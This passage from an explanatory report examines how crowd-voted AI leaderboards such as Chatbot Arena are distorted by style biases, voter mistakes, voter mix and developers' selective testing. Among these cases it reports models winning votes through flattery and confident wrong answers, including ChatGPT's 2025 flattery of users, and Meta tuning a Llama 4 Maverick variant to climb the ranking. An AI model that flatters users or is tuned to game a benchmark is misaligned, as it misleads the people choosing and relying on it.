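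When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall order barely moved, so the votes also have to be chosen for their effect. In a stricter test, the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped, which took about 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of votes that had to be dropped rose from 2 to 19. That is still very few of the 57,477 votes, but the increase shows that the intervals do protect readers who use them.

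Removing a whole model had wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with all its battles, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Models that had battled many others mattered most, because the fit uses them to compare models that rarely met. Arena avoids the worst of this when it retires a model from the list, because it keeps the model's old battles in the calculation.

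### Scores before the votes arrive

A new model takes days to collect enough votes, but many buyers want to know about it on the day of release. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates the new model's score in under an hour. It uses a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the difference between two scores shows which answer people would probably choose.

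AutoEval works in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and answers from recent battles on the site.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts, and these answers replace one side of each battle.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability. Its vote might be 70% for one answer and 30% for the other.
4. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

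Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted. To test the method, it trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and estimated scores for models released later. The estimated ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, and most estimates fell well within the intervals from human votes. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Arena says that human votes can't distinguish models within 5 points of each other either.

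These are good results, though they come from the company that offers the product. The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because models that are far apart are easy to order. In the November top ten, the leader was ahead of only the bottom six by more than 15 points. A buyer could use AutoEval on release day to learn that a model belongs near the top, but not to determine reliably whether it was third or seventh.

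Independent research by Kargi and Salinas shows why the form of the vote matters. They had eight general-purpose AI models judge battles among 55 models from Arena's data. The judges ranked the models well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their scores were off by 28 to 63 points on average. The judges exaggerated the differences, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low, apparently because each verdict counted as a full win, whether the judge had scored the answers 9 to 8 or 8 to 2. When Kargi and Salinas used probabilities instead, as AutoEval does, the average error fell to 17.9 points, which is still more than the gap between first and tenth place in early September.

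Arena's reward model was trained on votes from Arena's own users, so it should predict their choices better than general-purpose judges do. The company reports that it is 8–10% more accurate at this than leading models. It has also learned those voters' tastes, including any preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Arena acknowledges that these tastes change and that it must keep retraining the model on recent votes. The insurer can use AutoEval to decide quickly which new models deserve a trial, which is the use Arena suggests.

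## What sways a vote besides the quality of the answer

More votes narrow the confidence interval around a model's score, but they don't remove a bias that most voters share. If people tend to favour longer answers, a wordy model will keep its unearned lead however many people vote. Researchers have measured several such influences, mostly by checking what winning answers have in common.

### Length, headings and lists

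Length has the largest measured effect. In Showdown, Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. A 2,000-token gap is extreme, well over a thousand words. Long answers might also win because better models write them.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate the two explanations by adding terms for style to the Bradley-Terry regression. The method is known as style control:

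P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between their answers on one feature of style, and each g is the coefficient for how much that feature sways voters. The regression estimates the coefficients and the strengths together. The effects of style and strength can be separated because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others.

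LMSYS compared answers on four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. It then put all the features on a common scale. If it did so in the usual way, one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis with emoji and tone added.

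| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 | Approximate value of one unit in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | 4 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.014 | 3 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 | −1 |

The last column uses the 2024 coefficients where they exist. A typical difference in length is worth 43 points, which turns an even contest into a 56% win rate. The top ten models in Arena's November text ranking span only 26 points.

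Formatting has a much smaller effect on votes once answer length is accounted for. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from length, since answers with lists also tend to be long.

Suppose a model wins 55% of its battles against a rival, a lead of 35 points, and its answers are always one unit longer. The extra length is worth 43 points, so style control puts the model 8 points behind. xAI's Grok-2-mini fell in a similar way in 2024. It ranked 6th before the correction, 15th when LMSYS controlled for length only, and 18th when it controlled for length and formatting. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

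Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS gave the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make an answer both longer and better. The regression can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, so the model may score lower than it deserves. LMSYS hoped to settle this with randomised trials that deliberately varied style.

Even so, the corrected ranking is probably more useful to our insurer, which will tell any model to keep its letters to one page. A model that wins votes by writing three pages would lose that advantage.

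### Why search answers needed separate treatment

By contrast, on 26 August 2025 Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, without style control, the default for Search Arena, its ranking of models that search the web and cite their sources. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study those effects first.

Arena's announcement gave no figures, but *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had analysed about 12,000 votes from that spring. The length coefficient was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, so a single correction for length would be too strong for a factual question, such as when a shop opens, and too weak for a request to analyse a market.

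Voters favoured answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters apparently noticed that an answer had citations but rarely opened them. This effect is harder to correct for, because treating the number of citations as mere style would penalise models that cite well along with those that pad their answers with irrelevant citations.

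### Tone and flattery

In a 2025 analysis, LMArena had a Google model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

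These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because the cheerful models may also be better in other ways. In the regression, which controls for model strength, length and formatting, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. All are less than a fifth the size of the coefficient for length. Still, controlling for style and tone together lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

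Flattery is harder to measure. LMArena's category for very positive answers includes some flattery, since its sample answer opens by calling the user's question "very specific and delightful", but it also includes plain enthusiasm, so the coefficient doesn't isolate the effect of praising the user.

Surge AI, which supplies human ratings and training data to AI developers, lists flattery among the fastest ways to climb Arena's ranking. It also partly blames OpenAI's pursuit of a high rank for ChatGPT's flattery of its users in 2025. Its only evidence on votes is a set of examples. In one, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this "a thrilling challenge" and gave a plan with tables, while the losing answer explained that it was impossible. The winning answer was confident, well formatted and wrong as well as flattering, so it is hard to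 know which of these qualities won the vote.

### Position on the screen and the earlier conversation

In ordinary battles, the side an answer appears on hardly affects the vote. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. The left-hand answer won 35.8% of them, the right-hand answer won 36.7%, and the rest were ties. The right-hand answer won 50.6% of the votes that weren't ties, an advantage of about four points on the Elo scale. This advantage cancels out if each model appears equally often on both sides.

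When Arena began inserting battles into direct chats in 2026, it found that voters favoured the left-hand answer. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. For example, if the insurance employee has been revising a letter with one Claude model and a different Claude model writes one of the two new drafts, that draft has an advantage, perhaps because it continues in a style she has already accepted.

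Arena corrected for both biases in its text, vision, search and document rankings, the same way it corrects for style. One new term in the regression accounts for the advantage of the left-hand side in battles from direct chats. The other marks a model that has the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena's announcement does not include the size of either coefficient, so outsiders can't judge how much the biases would have changed the scores. Scale AI's Showdown, which also runs battles inside chats, launched in September 2025 with a similar term for the model already in the conversation.

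Some votes seem arbitrary. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies were often almost the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Choices like these add noise and pull scores closer together, but they don't consistently help any one model.

### Confident errors

Mathematics is a good test of whether voters notice mistakes, because many questions have one right answer. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 battles on such questions in which two AI judges agreed about which answers were correct. In 23% of them (about 490), one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. They often went wrong on calculations that need precision, such as discount rates and taxes. This matters to an insurer because a letter with a slightly wrong refund can look just as good as a correct one.

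In another 67% of the battles, both answers were right, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Jung and colleagues suspect that the style of explanation decided many of those votes.

LMSYS had compared voters with experts much earlier, for its 2024 paper. It took 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced one of two weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

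| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate among voters | Its win rate among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

LMSYS attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Both groups agreed on which model was better, but as a result of these mistakes, its lead in win rate was smaller among voters. This agreement is good evidence that voters can rank models that are far apart, as these were. It is weaker evidence that they can rank today's top ten, whose errors are probably harder to spot. On search answers, Miroyan and colleagues found that voters and experts agreed 68% of the time in a sample of 100, excluding ties, compared with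 the 50% expected from guessing.

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan is almost twice as large. Surge AI concluded that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward whatever looks impressive.

The 52% is difficult to interpret because Surge AI's article does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it treated ties. If it left out ties, its reviewers agreed with voters slightly less often than they would by chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% to 83% agreement in the other two studies, unless the sample contained unusually bad votes. If it counted ties as a third verdict, chance agreement would be about a third, and 48% would be less damning. Surge AI also claims that Arena has no quality control,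 although Arena discards votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily. Surge AI is right that this filter doesn't remove people merely for missing factual errors.

Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the verdict. In 2026 it launched its own ranking, Antidote, in which experts grade answers to prompts from their own past work, sometimes for hours. Much of the article announcing Antidote is about Arena's failings. Expert review is a sensible remedy, and the cake-pan error is real despite Surge AI's interest in reporting it. But the 52% should not be used as an estimate of how many Arena votes are wrong.

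### Arena's audit of factual claims

Arena acknowledged part of this problem in July 2026, when it added a ranking that combines votes with an automated check of facts. It had checked over 2 million claims: more than 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. The audit works as follows:

1. Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into individual claims. It keeps only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to verify on the web. The age of a president qualifies, but an opinion about his performance does not.
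2. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.
3. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the battle on facts, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
4. It fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual results together.

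The last step looks for the scores with the smallest composite loss, a combined measure of how badly they fit the votes and the factual results:

total loss = 0.75 × loss on votes + 0.25 × loss on facts + a small penalty on extreme scores

Arena chose a 25% weight for factual accuracy because that is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top without letting facts outweigh everything else. A ranking based only on facts would favor models that avoid making claims. When only one answer contains claims that can be checked, the battle counts as a tie on facts if those claims are true overall and as a loss for that answer if they are false overall. A model that refuses to answer therefore never loses on facts, and only the voters can penalize it.

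About 87% of claims in text battles were true, and 89% in search battles. Text answers averaged five claims each, which means about two false claims in every three answers. Search answers were slightly more accurate but had nearly ten claims each, so they averaged about one false claim per answer. The ranking uses the average truth of the claims, so a long answer with one false claim in ten ranks above a short answer with one in five.

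Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters liked a model and how factual it was, and concluded that the two are largely independent. This is compatible with Jung and colleagues' finding that voters picked the right answer in most maths battles where only one answer was right. Few battles offer such a clear choice, and most claims models make are true, so errors may decide too few votes to have much effect on a model's overall score.

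As the new weighting made facts count for more, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped heavily. Most open models also dropped to some degree, with exceptions such as Mistral Medium 3.5. Newer models were not always more accurate, as Google's most factual models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series. These results date from July, before the current leaders came out.

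The factual ranking is off by default, and readers can't choose how much weight it gets. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) warns that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. They also miss many errors that matter at work. For example, a web check can't catch a letter that misstates a customer's policy, because the policy is in the insurer's files. The checks can still help the insurer rule out models that often get public facts wrong. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government tasks, which are fairly close to the insurer's own work.

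### Whether presentation is part of a good answer

When Arena introduced the factual ranking, it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because a chatbot has to communicate well. This is fair, since the insurer's customers will read the letters, and a clear, kind refusal is better than a muddled one with the same facts.

If voters reward style because it makes answers clearer, the style they prefer should vary with the question, and to some extent it does. In Search Arena, the preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. In maths battles where both answers were right, Jung and colleagues' AI judge described 50% of the winning answers as concise and 48% as giving extra context, so these voters weren't simply choosing the longer answer.

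Other preferences have little to do with clarity. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as relevant ones, although they give the reader only false confidence in it. Scale AI found that people even favoured answers that took longer to load, after controlling for length and formatting. The company suggests that voters took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the result.

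So the defence works best for qualities a reader can judge from the text alone. The employee can tell which letter is kinder and easier to follow, but she has to open the policy to check whether it contains the flood exclusion the letter cites.

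## Who votes and what they ask

Arena's overall ranking averages over whoever visited the site and whatever they typed. A buyer's staff may differ from those visitors and ask different questions. Style control can remove the effect of length from a score, but it can't correct for these differences.

### What is known about the voters

The most detailed description of Arena's voters is almost three years old. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted, fewer than three times each on average. LMSYS found that 77% of their conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. LMSYS expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. In September 2025, Bloomberg still wrote that platforms of this kind drew mostly tech enthusiasts, though the article was about a competitor's launch.

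The audience has since grown to more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, with about 60 million conversations a month, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), which repeats Arena's own figures. Arena counted 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026, or about 6 million a month, so perhaps one conversation in ten produces a vote. Voting is voluntary, so people who enjoy comparing models have more influence on the ranking than people who just want an answer.

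Arena's ranking pages show the number of votes and models, but not how many people cast the 9.2 million text votes, where those people live or what work they do. Our insurer therefore can't tell how many of the votes, if any, came from claims handlers.

### What is known about the prompts

More is known about the prompts, because Arena releases some of its conversations. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts from their 135,634 battles into 400 narrow topics, and about 30% concerned software development and AI. Some prompts were tests that circulate among enthusiasts. For example, users asked 205 times how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Those prompts are too few to matter much. The share of software prompts is a bigger problem for a buyer who doesn't write software.

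That share has not shrunk. On 22 November 2026, Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts was based on 3.09 million votes, a third of the total. The insurer's main task is much rarer. Help with emails and letters made up 0.8% of prompts in LMSYS's 2024 analysis.

How far apart two models appear can depend on the mix of prompts. LMSYS showed this by giving GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B the same 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and 23 points. The numbers are rough because they come from only 30 prompts per topic and an AI judge, but an arena where users asked only for film recommendations would have ranked these two models almost level.

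The order of the models can change as well. Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately within 53 broader categories. The rankings for questions about home maintenance and servers each had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

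Jung and colleagues compared win rates, which depend partly on the opponents each model faced, so some of these shifts may be exaggerated. Still, data processing is fairly close to what an insurer does with claim files, and the overall ranking was a poor predictor of how well models did at it.

### Boards for topics, occupations and hard prompts

Arena's remedy is to publish its separate scores for different kinds of request as leaderboards of their own, or boards. It already had boards for coding, creative writing and individual languages when, on 5 November 2025, it added eight for occupational fields, according to Arena's changelog:

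- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
- mathematics
- legal and government
- medicine and healthcare

On the same day, it launched an Expert board, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the deepest reasoning and the most specificity. An older category for hard prompts includes about a third of all prompts.

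Arena assigns occupations to prompts, not voters. A tenant's question about an eviction notice would presumably count toward the legal board just as a solicitor's would. Arena also describes Expert prompts as coming from expert users, but it infers their expertise from the prompts.

Models change places between boards, as the figures for 22 November show. The creative writing scores are from Arena's board for that category.

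| Model | Overall (9.24 million votes) | Software and IT (3.09 million) | Creative writing (1.51 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st, 1,527 | 1st, 1,549 | 4th, 1,518 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2nd, 1,520 | 2nd, 1,548 | 2nd, 1,521 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th, 1,507 | 9th, 1,534 | 3rd, 1,518 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th, 1,502 | below 15th | 1st, 1,525 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks very differently overall, in creative writing and in software, but the ranks exaggerate the differences in its performance. Its expected win rate against Gemini 4 Carbon is 46% overall and 51% in creative writing. In software it is at least 22 points behind Carbon, which may be no worse than its 25-point deficit overall. Its software rank is lower partly because many other models have similar scores there.

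The differences on the Expert board can be much larger. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the Expert and general scores of 139 models in December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, which is nearly a tie. On Expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. A gap of 105 points means Opus should win about 65% of its battles against Grok on these prompts.

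"Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, typically gained 15 points on the Expert board, while other models typically lost nine. There were many exceptions, including Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without thinking and 52 with it.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The prompts may explain the gaps just as well, since a hard question gives a weaker model more chances to go wrong, whoever is judging. LMArena chose the prompts by their text, so it is hard to separate the two explanations using its data.

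### How the intervals widen

A narrower board has fewer votes, so its scores are less certain. Arena's French board, for example, had 52,096 votes on 178 models on 21 December 2025.

| Place | Maker | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu | 1,503 ± 47 | 179 | 1 to 38 |
| 2 | Google | 1,502 ± 31 | 425 | 1 to 27 |
| 3 | Google | 1,482 ± 21 | 1,111 | 1 to 37 |
| 7 | Alibaba | 1,478 ± 51 | 139 | 1 to 49 |

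On the overall board, a model with 72,000 votes had an interval of ±4. A French insurer that bought the Baidu model because it came first would be relying on 179 votes, too few to rule out 38th place. France's compar:IA has far more votes in French and would be a better source.

New models on the Expert board have the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 had 2,906 votes when it entered the September top ten. If 5.5% of them came from Expert prompts, its Expert score would be based on about 160 votes, with an interval of roughly ±54 points. A gap like the one between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 would still be visible, but most gaps between leading models would not. The overall score may therefore be the better guide in the first weeks after a release, even for a specialist.

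### Whether the voter's profession matters

If votes depended only on the question, a leaderboard for legal questions would suit a law firm no matter who had voted. Scale AI can test whether they do because it has its users' résumés. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sorted the voters in 108,176 Showdown battles into 12 professions by their latest job title, then checked whether including profession in a regression improved its predictions of the votes.

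Adding profession to the regression added 209 coefficients. Extra coefficients always improve the fit a little, so the test statistic would have been around 209 even if profession were irrelevant. It was 393, and still 305 after the researchers controlled for the topic of the prompt. So people in different professions prefer different models even when they ask about the same broad topic, though the test does not measure how large these differences are.

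This may be partly because professionals ask different questions within a topic. Gu and colleagues rated 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law, and 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine, as highly difficult, well above the shares for other users. Doctors asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while the public asked about sleep and exercise. In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did.

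Professionals also write few of the prompts about their own subjects. Only 3.7% of the prompts about law and policy came from legal professionals, and 11% of those about health came from healthcare workers. Even among questions about what a contract term means, only 6.3% came from legal professionals. If Arena's visitors are similar, its legal leaderboard mostly reflects the preferences of people without legal training. The leaderboard could still help the insurer choose a model for writing letters, since most of its customers have no legal training either, but it is poor evidence of which model interprets an exclusion clause correctly.

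Voters' opinions may affect their votes on contested subjects too. Jung and colleagues found 81 decided battles on political or historical disputes in which only one answer took a side. The partisan answer won 54% of them, but with so few votes, that is too close to half to show a general preference. The researchers worry that on such questions a ranking depends on the views of whichever group votes most.

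### Arenas that choose their voters

Some arenas recruit or check their voters. For its HUMAINE study, Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, set quotas for 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain, based on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants talked with two anonymous models and compared them on five dimensions, including trust and an overall winner. Prolific then weighted the results to match census figures, so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population.

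MedArena, from Stanford University, admits only clinicians. They sign in through Doximity, a professional network for doctors, or with their US healthcare provider identification number, according to Stanford HAI's *MedArena*. Otherwise it works much like Arena, and the clinicians ask their own medical questions. In the Allen Institute's SciArena, researchers ask about the scientific literature, and two models write answers that cite papers the system has retrieved.

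| Arena | Voters | Votes and models | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 23,404 members of the public | At least one comparison per person, 28 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| MedArena | Clinicians; 290 had signed up at an early count | 1,571 votes by November 2025, 12 models | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| SciArena | 102 researchers at its launch in 2025 | Over 13,000 votes, 23 models | OpenAI's o3 |

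Gemini 2.5 Pro's win in HUMAINE was unsurprising, since it also led Arena's text ranking for much of 2025. Participants disagreed about models lower in the ranking, mainly by age, and rankings differed more between age groups than between any other groups Prolific compared. A voter pool of mostly young enthusiasts would hide this difference. Participants also called 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, so people evidently learn little from a short chat about whether they can trust a model.

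Unlike the general crowd, clinicians ranked an older Google model above its more capable successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be chance, because 1,571 votes spread over 12 models gave each model about 260 battles and an interval of about ±42 points. When clinicians explained their choices, they mentioned depth, detail and clear presentation more often than accuracy, so style evidently influences expert voters too.

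SciArena's ranking differs more clearly from Arena's. The researchers who vote on SciArena put o3 first, while Arena's current text ranking has it 119th, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (95th) and an older ChatGPT model (101st). But SciArena's voters cast well over 100 votes each, so a few people with unusual tastes could influence its ranking far more than they could Arena's.

All three sets of results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they help little in choosing among today's models. They are more useful as evidence that the choice of voters can change the models' ranking.

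### Letting buyers weight the prompts

Jung and colleagues propose letting readers decide which prompts count towards the ranking. Their prototype shows the topics of Arena's prompts as a tree. A reader can select relevant branches, remove irrelevant ones and give a topic double weight, and the ranking updates immediately. Clicking on a topic shows real prompts, so the reader can check what a label such as "business" covers.

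Ten people tried the tool, including a credit analyst and an operations planner, and each had to choose one of ten models for a particular job. One participant, who had considered Claude Opus the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics that mattered to them. Several found that a promising category contained subtopics they didn't need. One disregarded a model's 100% win rate because it was based on very few votes. The study shows that people can use such a tool with some care, but it didn't test whether they ended up with better models.

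The calculation behind such a ranking is a weighted average:

win rate for a buyer = sum over topics of (share of the buyer's work × win rate on that topic)

Suppose the insurer is choosing between models A and B. The win rates below are invented, and the arena's shares are only loosely based on those of Arena.

| Type of prompt | Share of the arena's battles | Share of the insurer's work | A's win rate against B |
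|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 33% | 5% | 58% |
| Everyday questions and creative writing | 47% | 10% | 52% |
| Business and legal writing | 15% | 60% | 45% |
| Data and calculations | 5% | 25% | 42% |

With the arena's shares, A wins 0.33 × 58 + 0.47 × 52 + 0.15 × 45 + 0.05 × 42 = 52.4% of battles, a lead of about 17 rating points. With the insurer's shares, A wins 45.6%, so B leads by about 31 rating points. Both calculations use the same votes. A leads in the arena because its visitors ask about software more than six times as often as the insurer does.

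Arena's boards already allow a rough version of this. In April 2026, Arena (2026) released the full history of its rankings, with dozens of categories, and a buyer could average a model's scores in the relevant ones. Arena applies a similar idea in Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model predicted to handle it best.

Reweighting can't correct mistaken votes. If voters missed a miscalculated refund, giving calculations more weight makes their mistake count for more. Buyers can also adjust the weights until their favourite model wins, so the insurer should set them from its records of actual work before seeing any results.

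Reweighting also makes the result less certain. If the table rests on 1,000 battles between A and B, the arena's average has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The insurer's average has a margin of about 6, because 85% of its weight falls on 200 battles, so B's 54.4% could easily be luck. Telling whether B's lead is real would take about 1,800 arena battles between these two models, or about 500 comparisons on the insurer's own mix of tasks.

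## How model makers gain an advantage through testing and tuning

A company can choose which version of its model Arena's voters see. In April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The version of Maverick that appeared in second place on Arena was different from the one people could download.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta disclosed only in fine print that it had given Arena an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, according to an article from The Verge that Tsai quoted in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. The technology writer Malik (2025) called this "smoke and mirrors" in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*.

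In a response that Willison (2025) posted on 8 April, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to revise its rules.

By 12 April the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place drop probably exaggerates the difference, because neighbouring models often had very close scores. But anyone who downloaded Maverick in its first days because of its rank chose a model for which Arena had not yet published a score.

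In Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for rankings like Arena's had led Meta astray, because it had not produced the models that people used most and liked best in Meta's own products. He had an obvious reason to play down a ranking in which his model had just done badly, but he was still admitting that a company can raise its rank without making its product better.

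Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was harsher in an interview with the Financial Times. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had barely worked on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have known this only second-hand, but his account fits what Meta had disclosed in the fine print.

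### Private tests before a release

The experimental Maverick was one of many models that Meta tried on Arena that spring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the period before Llama 4's release. The study is the most detailed outside audit of Arena, combining records of 2 million battles and covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

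The researchers are not neutral, because many of them work for Cohere, which makes language models and competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to get fewer battles than proprietary models, whose makers keep the weights private.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted private tests using about 5,800 battles collected from Arena's website between January and March 2025. It found 27 models from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Another 16 on Arena's vision ranking brought Meta's total to 43. The makers received the scores privately and could choose to release only the variant that did best.

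Singh and colleagues describe this as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Large labs submit more because they develop more models. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count only four from Cohere, all submitted for the study's experiments, but their count stops in March and Arena's includes vision models.

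It is still disputed whether smaller companies knew they could test several variants. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that this is allowed, which suggests that the existing policy had not made it clear. Companies may have had equal access under the rules while only some knew to ask for it.

Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were testing several versions of their models at once well before 2025. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took first place on the 21st. The researchers doubt that a company could retake the lead so quickly without such testing. This evidence is circumstantial because they had not yet started collecting battles.

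### How much luck the best of 27 can have

Testing many variants can raise a score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes. By the rule given earlier, each measured score has a standard error of about 11 points, so some variants will score too high by chance and others too low. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the centre:

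expected error of the best score = 2.0 × 11 = 22 points

The company then releases the top scorer, which looks about 22 points better than it is. In Arena's November text ranking, an error of that size would put a model that belonged in tenth place within about four points of the leader. The error grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 9 points for three variants to 17 for ten and 25 for fifty.

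New votes reduce this error. The company picked the variant because its first 1,000 votes were lucky, but it didn't select the votes that arrive after the release, so a score based on those is as likely to be too low as too high. If Arena keeps the first 1,000 votes in the calculation and adds 2,000 new ones, the expected error falls from 22 points to about 7. With 10,000 new votes, it falls to 2.

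Real variants also differ in how much voters like them, and that difference persists in new votes. A variant Meta has tuned to be chatty and enthusiastic will please next month's visitors too, because their tastes are much the same. The table shows how the two effects combine for 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, assuming that their true scores also follow a bell curve.

| Typical true difference from the average variant (standard deviation) | Expected lead of the top scorer over the average variant | Part that remains after many fresh votes |
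|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 | 0 |
| 10 points | 30 | 13 |
| 20 points | 46 | 35 |
| 40 points | 83 | 77 |

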